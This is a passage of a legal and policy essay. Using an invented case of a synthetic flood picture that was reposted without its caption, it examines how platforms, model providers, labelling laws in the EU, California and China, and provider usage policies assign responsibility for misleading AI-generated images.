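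He also rejects the complaint that removing content violates free speech, because free-speech rights protect people from governments, and a private company may remove what it likes. Critics who reply that social media are now the public square seem to imply that companies must never remove anything, which would protect fake restaurant reviews and racist lies about disease. He also doesn't think the debates there are very valuable. People post the way children talk on a playground, to have fun and fit in, but many readers treat the results as serious news, which describes Ben and Carla fairly well.

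A defender of free speech can accept that companies may remove false content but deny that they must. Record and Miller warn that letting huge companies filter for truth gives them the power to decide what is true. Campbell admits that it can be hard to tell what is false, and compares the company to a person on a beach who can't tell whether a swimmer is drowning. But a needless rescue does a swimmer little harm, whereas deleting a real flood warning could lead to a driver's death. For the first half hour, a platform's staff would know no more about Ana's picture than Carla did. A duty to remove everything false would push them to delete doubtful warnings, including true ones.

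A duty not to amplify is easier to defend, because a company can meet it without deciding whether the content is true. In India, after mobs killed people over rumours on WhatsApp, the company began to label forwarded messages and stopped users from forwarding a message to more than five groups. Before the 2020 US election, Twitter opened a comment box whenever somebody pressed the retweet button, which is close to what Marin recommends. A platform could similarly show a realistic picture of an emergency only to the account's followers until somebody confirms it. This would also slow the spread of true warnings.

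Once the road authority reports that the tunnel is dry, the company no longer has to guess, so the main objection to removal disappears. Leaving Ben's post up without a correction would then be worse than anything Carla did. The company can also look up which accounts it showed the picture to and send them the correction, which neither Ben nor Carla can do.

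## What the law expects of the companies that provide the models

Unlike the platform, the company whose model generated the flood picture never dealt with Carla, and it may not know that Ben posted anything. It does know that a small share of its pictures will mislead somebody. American courts have often considered what a company owes when it knows that some customers will misuse its product but not which ones, and they have usually held that it owes the victims nothing.

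### Helping somebody else do wrong

A person who helps a wrongdoer can share the liability for aiding and abetting. The leading recent decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Victims of an ISIS attack in Istanbul sued several social media companies that knew ISIS supporters were using their sites to recruit and raise money. The Court dismissed the claim because the companies had treated ISIS like any other user and had taken no part in the attack. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the Court remarked that criminals can also misuse "cell phones, email, or the internet generally".

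The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico had sued seven American gunmakers, arguing that they knew some dealers were selling guns illegally to traffickers and kept supplying those dealers. The justices had little doubt that this was true, but they unanimously rejected the claim. An ordinary merchant isn't liable for every misuse of its goods, even if it knows that some buyers will misuse them. Failing to stop a crime rarely counts as helping with it unless the person had a separate duty to act.

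For contrast, Justice Kagan's opinion describes a mail-order pharmacy that sold morphine to a small-town doctor before 1943. He was buying at least 300 times as much as an average doctor needed. The Bureau of Narcotics had warned the pharmacy that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source, but it gave him special discounts on his largest orders and pressed him to buy more. The court upheld the pharmacy's conviction because it had gone beyond selling to him and worked to make his business succeed.

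Mexico also complained that criminals could deface the guns' serial numbers, much as a screenshot of a synthetic picture loses the picture's metadata. The justices replied that federal law didn't require better serial numbers and that failing to improve them didn't make the gunmakers accomplices. Their reasoning would be weaker if a statute required a durable mark.

A Harvard Law Review comment on the case of the same name, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), criticises the justices for treating a failure to prevent misuse as mere inaction. Companies have little reason to reduce harm to outsiders while the harmful activity is profitable, and lawsuits can give them one. The objection is strong for image models, since a provider decides how its product works and can change it for every user at once. Justice Jackson had also written in *Taamneh* that the ruling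 was narrow and that other facts might lead to a different result (Akerman, *Social media companies not liable for aiding and abetting ISIS*).

Specific warnings did not change the outcome in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for the music industry sent it 163,148 notices about connections that people had used to copy music illegally. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for copying and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury had earlier awarded the music companies $1 billion.

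In March 2026 the Supreme Court held that Cox was not liable for its subscribers' infringement. A provider of a service is liable for a customer's infringement only if it intended people to use the service that way, and knowing that they do isn't enough. Copyright owners can prove intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the rule far too generous to providers. She wrote that it would let a company sell a connection, without being liable, to a customer who says that his last provider cut him off for years of piracy. She would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as a third basis for liability, under which judges can sometimes infer intent from what a company knew.

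The drivers outside the tunnel would have a weaker case than any of these claimants. A provider can be liable for helping someone only if that person did something unlawful, and Ben may have broken no law. Even if he had, the provider had never heard of him and treated Ana's request like everyone else's.

A company could still put itself in the pharmacy's position if it advertised a tool for blurring watermarks as a way to pass off synthetic clips as news, because it would be encouraging the deception. Plenty of software can blur watermarks, as someone did on the clip of the runaway stretcher. A firm that sells a general photo editor would not be encouraging deception.

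These rulings don't protect a company from claims about its own carelessness. Mexico's complaint was mostly about negligence, but Congress had barred most such lawsuits against gunmakers, so Mexico had to show that the companies were accomplices. No such statute protects image providers, but the drivers would gain little by suing for negligence, because the law seldom compensates people for lost time alone.

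German criminal law sets a lower bar in one respect. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) concluded that a developer, a researcher or a company's legal representative could be guilty of assisting a user who generates images of child sexual abuse. The helper must act intentionally, but German law accepts conditional intent, which means seeing a crime as possible and being willing to accept it. Whether a model's maker has that intent may depend on what the model is for and how well the maker moderates its output. Making a picture of a flood isn't a crime, so the analysis wouldn't apply to Ana's provider.

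### When the model's words are the problem

Twitter, the gunmakers and Cox could all argue that somebody else did the wrong. That argument is harder to make for a company whose own model writes a false statement. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

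*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes at length the judge's three separate reasons for rejecting the defamation claim. One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's summary as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, he had seen repeated warnings about it, and the lawsuit it summarized was newer than the model's information. Within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false.

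Walters also failed to show fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make mistakes. The judge answered that this would make OpenAI liable however careful it was, which is strict liability. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, while OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that OpenAI led the industry in its efforts to reduce errors. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

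Goldman thinks that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits of this kind will fail. He also notes that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which judges will measure it. But the judge's reasoning about disclaimers depended on a particular reader having seen them. If Riehl had pasted the summary into an email, the warnings would have stayed in ChatGPT's window, as Ana's caption stayed in her chat, and the recipient would have had no reason to doubt the summary.

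Under the American rule on repetition, OpenAI would be liable for the copy only if copying was reasonably to be expected, and people routinely copy text from chatbots. OpenAI could reply that the fault lies with a user who ignores the warnings and passes the text on unchecked. That reply seems fair when the user is a journalist, but it is weaker when the company has built the product so that people can paste its answers straight into their work.

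A later lawsuit might have clarified a company's legal responsibility once it has been warned that its AI is making false claims. Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its AI had falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He said it kept doing so after he complained. Meta settled in August, before any judge ruled on the question, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI.

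Section 230 protected Ilena Rosenthal when she reposted somebody else's article, but it probably doesn't cover what a model generates. It covers only other people's content, and anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of content counts as its provider. A chatbot that invents an accusation has at least partly created it. In the 2023 argument of a case heard alongside *Taamneh*, Justice Gorsuch suggested as much when he remarked that AI-written poetry and polemics go beyond selecting what other people have written.

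Providers have a better argument about pictures like Ana's. She chose the tunnel and the water, so the company can say that the idea was hers and the model only carried it out. Judges might still find that the model contributed a lot by drawing a realistic scene from one sentence. Their finding would hardly matter in the tunnel case, because the misleading claim that the picture was a photograph of a real flood came from Ben's post, and the platform that carried the post would keep its protection.

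Defamation law also doesn't help people whom chatbots misled about bixonimania, because the chatbots' answers harmed nobody's reputation. A patient who got the wrong treatment as a result would have to argue that the chatbot was a badly designed product.

### Models as defective products

Product liability is the area of law most willing to hold a manufacturer responsible for what customers do. A chair has to bear the weight of someone standing on it, because manufacturers know that people stand on chairs. Under the usual American test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and not using it made the product unsafe. Those risks include foreseeable misuse.

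Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026), in *Deepfake Liability*, propose applying this test to image models. They focus mainly on sexual deepfakes, whose victims have almost nobody to sue. The users who make the deepfakes are hard to identify and usually have no money, and Section 230 protects the platforms. The companies that build the models earn the profits, know about the harm and are in the best position to prevent it. Under their proposal, a model would be defective if it lets people easily, anonymously and untraceably create sexual images of identifiable people. Companies would have to compensate the victims and might also have to give up the profits they made from the defect.

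They concede that product liability may not cover political deepfakes, given how strongly American law protects political speech, but they hope that safeguards built for sexual images will also reduce political fakes. That effect may be limited, because a filter that blocks nude images of real people wouldn't block Ana's picture of a flooded tunnel. Making images traceable would help somewhat, since the road authority could have found Ana sooner, but the provider would then have to keep a record of who made every image, including jokes.

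*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) suggests a more basic objection. Two mushroom pickers relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate what they picked and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It reasoned that product liability was designed for physical objects and that applying it to ideas would frighten authors and publishers. A company could argue that a picture is also expression, and that an injury caused by someone believing it is like the mushroom pickers' injury.

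The argument is weaker when the claim is about the software rather than the picture. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide go ahead against Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. On that approach, a missing watermark could be a defect in an image model, but the picture of the flood would not be one.

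A bigger difficulty is that the right safeguard depends on how valuable the harmless uses are. Hardly anyone has a good reason to make a sexual image of a real person without consent, so a model can refuse to make one with almost no loss. But people have plenty of good reasons to want a picture of a flood, including films, training exercises and jokes. Refusing to make one would punish Ana for what Ben did, so the realistic alternative design is a model that marks its images as synthetic.

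The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Judges deciding whether the product was defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, and the company stays fully liable even if a third party's act also contributed to the damage. So if the model was defective, the company couldn't avoid liability by blaming Ben.

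But the directive covers almost none of the harm in the tunnel case. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, lost time or damage to reputation, and only individuals can claim, so the road authority couldn't recover the cost of its inspection. Under the preamble, the content of digital files isn't a product, so a driver who crashed on the diversion would still have to claim that the model was defective because it didn't mark its output, and show that a mark would have prevented the crash.

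### Laws that require a mark

Laws that require synthetic content to be marked avoid much of this trouble, because a regulator can enforce them without tracing any particular injury. The EU, California and China have each passed one, and they divide the duties quite differently.

| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California's AI Transparency Act | China's labelling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Must put a machine-readable mark in synthetic output and make it detectable | Must add a hidden mark, offer a visible one and supply a free detector | Must add a visible label and a hidden one in the file |
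| Person who makes the content | Must disclose deepfakes, unless the use is purely personal | No duty | Must declare it when posting online |
| Person who passes it on | No duty | No duty | Must declare it when posting online, and must not maliciously remove a label |
| Platform | No duty under Article 50 for content it only hosts | Large platforms must show provenance data and not knowingly strip it, from 1 January 2027 | Must check uploads and label them |
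| Start | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |

An amending law made an exception to the EU date, giving companies whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to begin marking, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the business federation FEDIL. A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for proving compliance.

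Providers don't have to mark output when their system only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change the material. The Minneapolis frame shows why the limits of this exception matter. "Enhancing" a screenshot sounds like standard editing, but a company that relied on the feature's name instead of what the feature did to the picture would wrongly apply the exception.

The duty to tell *people* that content is synthetic falls on deployers, the Act's term for those who use an AI system under their own authority. They must disclose deepfakes, which include realistic images of existing places and events as well as people, so a convincing image of a flood in a real tunnel could qualify. But the Act excludes anyone using the system for a personal, non-professional activity, so Ana probably has no duty to disclose that a joke she sent to eight friends was synthetic.

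That exclusion may be narrow. Ravinote (2026), a blog that summarised the draft guidelines in May, reports that a person who generates a deepfake of a mayor and posts it publicly can't claim the exclusion. If regulators follow the draft, Ana's exemption would depend on the size of her audience and on whether she was working.

Ben, who did post publicly, isn't covered at all. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), those who only pass on content made by others, including platforms and broadcasters, are not deployers. The Commission "strongly encourage[s]" them to preserve the marking, but the Act doesn't require it. ZDF would therefore probably have owed no disclosure under Article 50 for broadcasting a stranger's Sora clip without checking its watermark, even if the duty had applied in February. If ZDF's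 own staff had generated the clip, the broadcaster would have been a deployer.

The Commission also limits a deployer's responsibility for how its content spreads. The label must be clear to the "targeted and foreseeable audience" when they first see the content, and deployers who rely on others to distribute it should take proportionate steps to keep the label visible, for example through contracts. Deployers outside the EU aren't bound if the content reaches Europeans through channels they could not foresee or control. The Los Angeles makers of the "Trump Gaza" video, who had shared it with only a few people, would have a good argument today that the duty didn't apply to them.

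When a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer still has to disclose it, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. This avoids the problem that troubled Judge Mendez in California, where the required disclaimer could have filled the screen. Mondaq's *AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) transparency obligations* interprets "evidently" strictly, so that any ambiguity rules out this exception.

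The word "evidently" creates a difficulty for realistic jokes. A video of Trump sunbathing in a golden Gaza resort is evidently satirical to most viewers, but a picture of a flooded tunnel isn't without its caption. A discreet disclosure is also the easiest to lose. A line in the closing credits informs viewers who watch to the end, but the next person to share a ten-second extract will leave it out without noticing.

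California's law applies to providers with more than a million monthly users and covers pictures, video and audio but not text. Providers must put a hidden mark in the file, but users choose whether to add a visible label. Judging by the earlier figures, leaving that choice to users is sensible for most pictures but a mistake for realistic pictures of emergencies.

The more promising part takes effect in January 2027. Large platforms will then have to tell users about provenance data in uploaded files, and they may not knowingly strip data that follows a widely adopted standard. The rule targets the failure that Washington Post reporters found in 2025, although Ana's picture might have lost its metadata in the messaging app before Ben uploaded it.

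Of the three, only China places a clear duty on Ben. People who post synthetic content there must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool, and nobody may maliciously delete or hide a label. Since Ben knew that the picture came from a model, posting it publicly without a declaration would break the rule even if he had lost the caption by accident. Carla could hardly declare something she didn't know, so in her case the system depends on the platform, which must label a file as synthetic if the metadata shows this, as possibly synthetic if only the user says so, and as suspected if its own checks find traces of synthesis. The "suspected" label would be useful to a duty officer, and platforms elsewhere could adopt it without waiting for a law.

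The Chinese rules also let a user ask for output without a visible label if the company explains the user's duties and keeps a record of the request for at least six months. Such a record would make it easy to find whoever made the Lancaster bridge picture, but also a satirist whom an official disliked. A government can require Ben to type a two-word label under a picture without requiring companies to keep these records.

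## What provider usage policies say, and what they leave to users

Outside China, the most detailed rules for someone in Ana's position are often in her contract with the company whose model she used. Each large provider publishes a usage policy that sets out what users may do with the model and its output, and users accept it as part of the terms when they open an account. Ana probably accepted hers without reading it, and Ben may never have seen it.

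### Five sets of rules

OpenAI spreads its rules over several documents. Its *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit using the company's services to "manipulate or deceive people". Its *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid users to present output as human-made and require them to follow the *Sharing & publication policy*, an old page that still offers stock wording about GPT-3, a model from 2020. That policy requires anyone who posts output on social media to show that it is AI-generated "in a way no user could reasonably miss or misunderstand". None of the other four companies has such a strict disclosure rule, but OpenAI keeps it where few users will look. OpenAI also seems to have written the rule for text, since the page refers to "prompts or completions", and it is unclear whether the rule covers pictures. For one tool that creates synthetic voices, the *Service terms* (2026) go further and forbid customers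 to deliberately remove signs of AI origin.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December of that year. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to an archived record, ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. It applies together with Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Midjourney has a contract, its *Terms of Service* (2026), and a less formal list of rules, its *Community Guidelines*. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, makes the Grok model and sets out its rules in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) and *Terms of Service* (2026). OpenAI and SpaceXSI have separate or additional terms for people in Europe, so the table shows the terms that users elsewhere accept.

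| Company and dates | Who is responsible for output | What counts as deception | Must users disclose AI? | Removing marks | Later sharing by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January and November 2026 | The user | Deceiving or manipulating people, or presenting output as human-made; intent not mentioned | Yes on social media, under the old sharing page | Express ban for one voice tool only | Voice customers must bind their own users; otherwise nothing |
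| Google, December 2024 | Not covered in this policy | Mostly misleading claims made "in order to deceive" | Only when impersonating someone | No express rule | Nothing |
| Anthropic, October 2025 and November 2026 | The user for inputs; outputs are at the user's own risk | Misleading information about events, among other things; intent not mentioned | For public chatbots, high-risk advice and some election content | No express rule | Nothing |
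| Midjourney, May 2026 | The user, "solely" | Intentionally misleading recipients, or "actually" deceiving anyone | No general duty | No express rule | Users should consider how others might view their images |
| SpaceXSI, August and October 2026 | The user, including all consequences | Misleading others, fabricating evidence; intent not mentioned | Users must be transparent about AI and may have to add a label | Banned | Nothing |

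### Intent, effect and carelessness

Four of Google's five rules on deception end with the words "in order to deceive", which requires purpose in the Model Penal Code's sense. The rule against misrepresenting where content came from applies only if the user claims that a human alone created it, and Ben made no such claim. If he were a Google user who deleted the caption to frighten commuters, he would still violate the ban on "other deceptive actions", but he would break no rule if he lost the caption by accident.

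Midjourney forbids users to "intentionally mislead" recipients of an image about its nature or source. Another clause forbids using images "to attempt to or to actually deceive or defraud anyone". An attempt has to be deliberate, but people can deceive someone by accident, and Midjourney doesn't explain whether the clause covers that.

Anthropic's usage policy bans creating or spreading misleading information about events, without mentioning the user's state of mind. Ana could break this rule by asking Claude, Anthropic's model, to write a fake flood warning and sending it to her friends without telling them it was fake, even if she only wanted to make them laugh.

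OpenAI's rule about real people is broader still. Users may not use someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", so a user can break the rule without intending to deceive anyone and without anyone being confused. The rule covers a picture of the mayor in the flood but not a picture of the flood alone. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) also prohibited making content that "is used to" mislead others, without specifying who does the misleading. On a literal reading, Ana would have broken that rule when Ben posted her picture, though OpenAI almost certainly did not intend this.

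On any sensible reading, Ana's captioned joke breaks no rule at any of the five companies. She told her friends what the picture was and met even Midjourney's request to think about how others might see it. Anthropic also forbids users to facilitate the disruption of transport systems. Her picture did help to close a road, but nobody would normally say she facilitated the disruption.

These rules mostly don't apply to Ben. Anthropic applies its policy to "anyone who submits inputs", and he submitted none. Midjourney's terms can bind people who merely receive or distribute images, but only after it has shown them the terms, and Ana didn't include the terms with her joke image. If Ben has his own Midjourney account, the rule that fits him best is the ban on publicly reposting other people's creations without permission. Midjourney could therefore discipline him more easily for copying Ana's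 picture than for carelessly turning it into a false report.

None of the five companies uses recklessness, the standard Minnesota chose for election deepfakes. Rules that require intent don't cover a user who notices that a post will probably mislead people and doesn't care. Rules that ignore intent cover that user but also anyone who forgets a caption, so the company has to decide which of them to punish.

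Anthropic's rules may also prohibit some useful research. They ban manipulating the sources that AI systems draw on by adding content that misrepresents its authorship. If Osmanovic Thunström used Claude to write her bixonimania preprints now, she would arguably break the rule. Google reserves the right to make exceptions for scientific, educational, documentary and artistic work, which seems wiser.

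### "Solely responsible"

Midjourney makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether an image is fit to use or redistribute, and says "we will not be involved" if a user harms somebody. OpenAI's *Business terms* make customers "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs", and SpaceXSI leaves its users to bear "any consequences, costs, or liabilities".

There is a reasonable case for such clauses. Only Ana knows why she wants a picture of a flooded tunnel, and she chooses the caption and the audience. A film crew or a hoaxer could type the same request. Once she saves the file, the provider can't see where it goes. A company responsible for every later use would refuse more requests or watch its customers more closely, including the majority who have done nothing wrong.

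These arguments support making users responsible for their purpose, their words and their choice of audience, but not "solely" responsible. The provider can foresee much better than any user how many of its pictures will mislead people. It also decides whether pictures have a visible mark by default, whether the public gets a working detector, and how fast its staff answer a road authority. Similarly, a car rental firm can fairly charge drivers for crashes they cause, but not for a crash caused by worn brakes.

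Midjourney makes users' images public by default, and only its more expensive plans include the feature that hides them. If Ana had made her picture there on a basic plan, strangers could have seen it without her caption before she sent it to anyone.

Providers can also trace files better than the argument assumes. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) described internal search tools, built on similar systems for ChatGPT's images, that could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy". OpenAI has since closed Sora. Such tools can't follow every copy around the internet, but they can recognise one that somebody sends in, and the road authority needs only that. Grok's output may never leave the platform where it was generated. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that Grok is built into X, so people can post what it generates publicly and it can go viral there.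 Elon Musk controls both X and the company that makes Grok. Yet X's own terms, which govern Grok on its platform, also make users responsible for prompts and output, as CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reports.

The clauses have less legal force than their wording suggests. A contract binds the people who accept it, and the drivers in the queue never accepted Midjourney's terms. Midjourney states that it isn't liable to "any third party", but its agreement with Ana can't remove a stranger's right to sue. The agreement does require Ana, as far as the law allows, to cover the company's costs, including lawyers' fees, if somebody else sues it over her use of the service. Anthropic and SpaceXSI ask individual users for a similar promise, while OpenAI asks only businesses. Anthropic also disclaims liability to its users "even if the damages are foreseeable",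 which excludes the foreseeability test that courts would otherwise use to decide whether the company was careless.

A ban on deception may achieve little alone. In the earlier invented example, 40 cases a day involve emergency pictures. If the person who generated the picture meant to mislead people in one in five of those cases, full compliance with the ban would prevent 8 cases a day. A visible mark would prevent 20, and it would still be on the picture when it reached people who had never accepted a policy.

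### What providers tell their models

Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that many developers not only set rules for users but also train their models to avoid output that would break those rules. For example, the risks Meta tried to reduce in Llama 2 closely matched the bans in the model's licence. But a model can judge only the request and any other information it has about the user, and Ana's request may look exactly like a hoaxer's.

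Anthropic gives Claude more general guidance on harm that other people cause in the constitution it published in January 2026, a document about the model's values and behaviour. The constitution generally treats direct harm as worse than harm that happens through "the free actions of a third party". It compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a student who later breaks into a house. The first is more to blame, even if both did something wrong. Claude's own initiatives also have to meet a higher standard than actions a user requested. If the same principle applied to an image model, its provider would have more to answer for if the model added a television channel's logo to Ana's flood on its own initiative than if she had asked for it.

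This is close to Hart and Honoré's principle about free and informed acts, but Anthropic lets the third party's choice reduce the weight of the harm without cancelling it. A model that followed the guidance couldn't ignore the possible consequences of Ana's request just because someone else would be responsible for any deception.

Anthropic also asks Claude to imagine a thousand people sending the same message and to choose the best way of responding to all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million means harm. Others are fine even if most senders mean harm, because the possible harm is small or the benefits are large. A provider has to think this way because its model will receive the same request many times, whereas an individual user can't easily do so. If a thousand people ask for a realistic picture of a flood in a real tunnel,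 few are likely to be planning a hoax, and a false alarm usually wastes time and money but doesn't kill anyone. Marking the pictures therefore makes more sense than refusing every request.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, whose 2025 versions told models to assume that users had good intentions, much as Ana may assume that Ben will be decent. But guidance of this kind has no effect once the model has delivered the picture, so it could not have reminded Ben to retype the caption.

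### Whom providers punish

Providers mostly look for violations inside their own services. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and user reports, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, describes a similar mix of automated systems and human review. These systems can examine Ana's request, but they won't detect Ben's post unless somebody reports it.

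This may explain why Eliot Higgins, who labelled his pictures of Trump's arrest, was the one who said he had lost access to Midjourney. Midjourney's present ban on intentionally misleading people wouldn't cover what he did, but its rule against making images of real people that "could be used" to harass, defame or otherwise harm might. Labelling a picture doesn't satisfy that rule, since the picture could still be used harmfully. Midjourney also seems to have responded by blocking the word "arrested" in prompts, according to TechYes' *Deepfake viral ai misinformation midjourney stops free trials*, which affected everyone who wanted to depict an arrest.

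In July 2023 Midjourney banned a video editor named Brown over deepfake-style images. Dataconomy's *Midjourney bans a video editor over deepfake esque content* (2023) approved of the ban, though it called the images "a potent demonstration of AI's potential". Two well-publicised bans can't show how Midjourney usually treats people, because reporters don't hear from hoaxers who lose their accounts quietly. But users have little protection against a mistaken ban, because Midjourney reserves the right to ban anyone "at any time, and for any reason". OpenAI and SpaceXSI at least offer an appeal.

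OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports about accounts they have banned for misuse. Most of the cases are scams, hacking and influence campaigns, where the intention to deceive is obvious, so they offer little guidance on a joke picture posted without a caption. Providers could fill this gap by publishing how many accounts they suspend for misleading pictures, how many of those pictures had labels, and how many users won an appeal.

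### Rules that reach beyond the user

The Partnership on AI's voluntary framework gives separate duties to builders, creators and distributors, which avoids one weakness of these contracts. The duties are broadly for builders to provide ways of marking content, for creators to disclose synthetic elements, especially where not knowing about them would change how people see the content, and for distributors to label what they can identify. In the Partnership on AI's case study *Synthetic Media Framework* (2024), OpenAI classes itself as a builder and cites its sharing policy as proof that it has long supported disclosure. It also describes its research on marking images, but the sharing policy leaves disclosure to creators.

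The framework has no penalties. X has a narrower rule that stops revenue payments for 90 days to accounts that post AI-generated war videos without disclosing that they are AI-generated. The rule applies to whoever posts the video, even if someone else made it, and it removes a common reason for posting fakes. But it wouldn't affect Ben, because he isn't paid for his posts and the rule doesn't cover a flooded tunnel.

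The rule may also be hard on people like Carla, who can't disclose what they don't know. X could excuse honest mistakes, but then careless accounts would claim to have made one. It could instead expect paid accounts to check war footage before posting it, which seems fair because they earn money from their reach and can spend some time checking.

### When a maker should disclose

Whatever the contracts require, there is a decent moral case for telling people that a realistic picture is synthetic. Telling them usually takes a few seconds, the maker may be the only person who knows for certain, and photographs are useful as evidence only while most people don't fake them.

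The case for a duty to disclose is weaker if the duty depends on the tool. Readers know what a novel is, so nobody expects a warning on every page, and Ana's friends might have understood her joke without a caption. A duty to disclose every use of AI would cover someone who used a model to brighten a genuine photograph, but not someone who posted an old flood photograph without its date.

Disclosure can also hurt honest people. Höltervennhoff's team found that labels can make people doubt true claims, and Robin, the fictional blogger, got less credit for a helpful post written with AI. If honest people lose credit and credibility by disclosing, they have a reason not to, and dishonest people won't disclose anyway.

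A better principle is that anyone who shows a realistic picture to people who will probably take it as a record of an event, and may act on that belief, should tell them what it is. Ana did so in her caption, and Ben should have told his followers too. Someone who posts an old flood photograph should give its date. The duty is stricter for larger audiences and more urgent subjects, so Higgins had more reason than Ana to put this information on the pictures themselves.

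This duty passes to anyone who knows the truth, so it can protect people beyond the first audience. In the tunnel case, the harm happened to people further away. Once Ana had told Ben that the picture was a joke, he could tell his followers, which she could not do herself. The protection fails when the picture reaches someone who never learns the truth, as it did with Carla, and that is the best moral reason for providers to mark the file.

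### Changes worth making, and their costs

Providers should prohibit users from presenting realistic output as a record of a real event when they know people will probably believe it, or when they knowingly ignore that risk. This rule would cover reckless users but not those who merely forgot a caption. It would also restrict satirists who want to fool their audience briefly before revealing the joke. An exception could allow this if the reveal comes quickly and nobody is likely to act before then, which would protect most hoax interviews but not fake reports of floods.

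Realistic pictures of emergencies in real places should carry a visible mark by default, and users should be able to switch it off. If a fifth of users did so, and their pictures were as risky as the rest, the mark would prevent 16 cases a day in the invented example instead of 20. In practice it would prevent fewer than 16, because hoaxers would be the first to switch it off. Film-makers would need an extra click to remove the mark, and the software would sometimes mark a disaster scene from a fantasy novel by mistake.

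More companies should ban removing marks to hide where content came from, as OpenAI's terms for synthetic voices roughly do. SpaceXSI's rule is too broad because it prohibits "stripping" metadata without mentioning intent. A screenshot strips metadata, so a user who sends one to a friend may break the rule without knowing. Satirists who fear retaliation from an official could safely leave marks in place if the marks contain no personal details, and OpenAI states that its own don't identify the user or the prompt.

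Providers could also replace "solely responsible" with a clause that makes users responsible for their purpose, words and audience, and the company responsible for its defaults, detector and response to reports. The company could promise to tell a public authority within an hour whether a picture came from its model. Officials might try to use that service to find people who mock them, so the company should disclose only whether its model made the picture and require a court order for anything about the user.

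The easiest improvement is a sentence next to the download button warning that a caption won't stay with the file. Ana would see it while she could still ask for the words to go on the picture, and she could ignore the warning if words on the picture would ruin the joke.

All this would be harder on some artists than on Ana. An artist who wants viewers to wonder whether a flood really happened can't put "AI" across the water without ruining the work. In a gallery the uncertainty does little harm, because visitors expect invention and don't report the flood to the road authority. On a public feed the artist would have to disclose the use of AI in a caption and accept that some viewers will read it before they look at the image.
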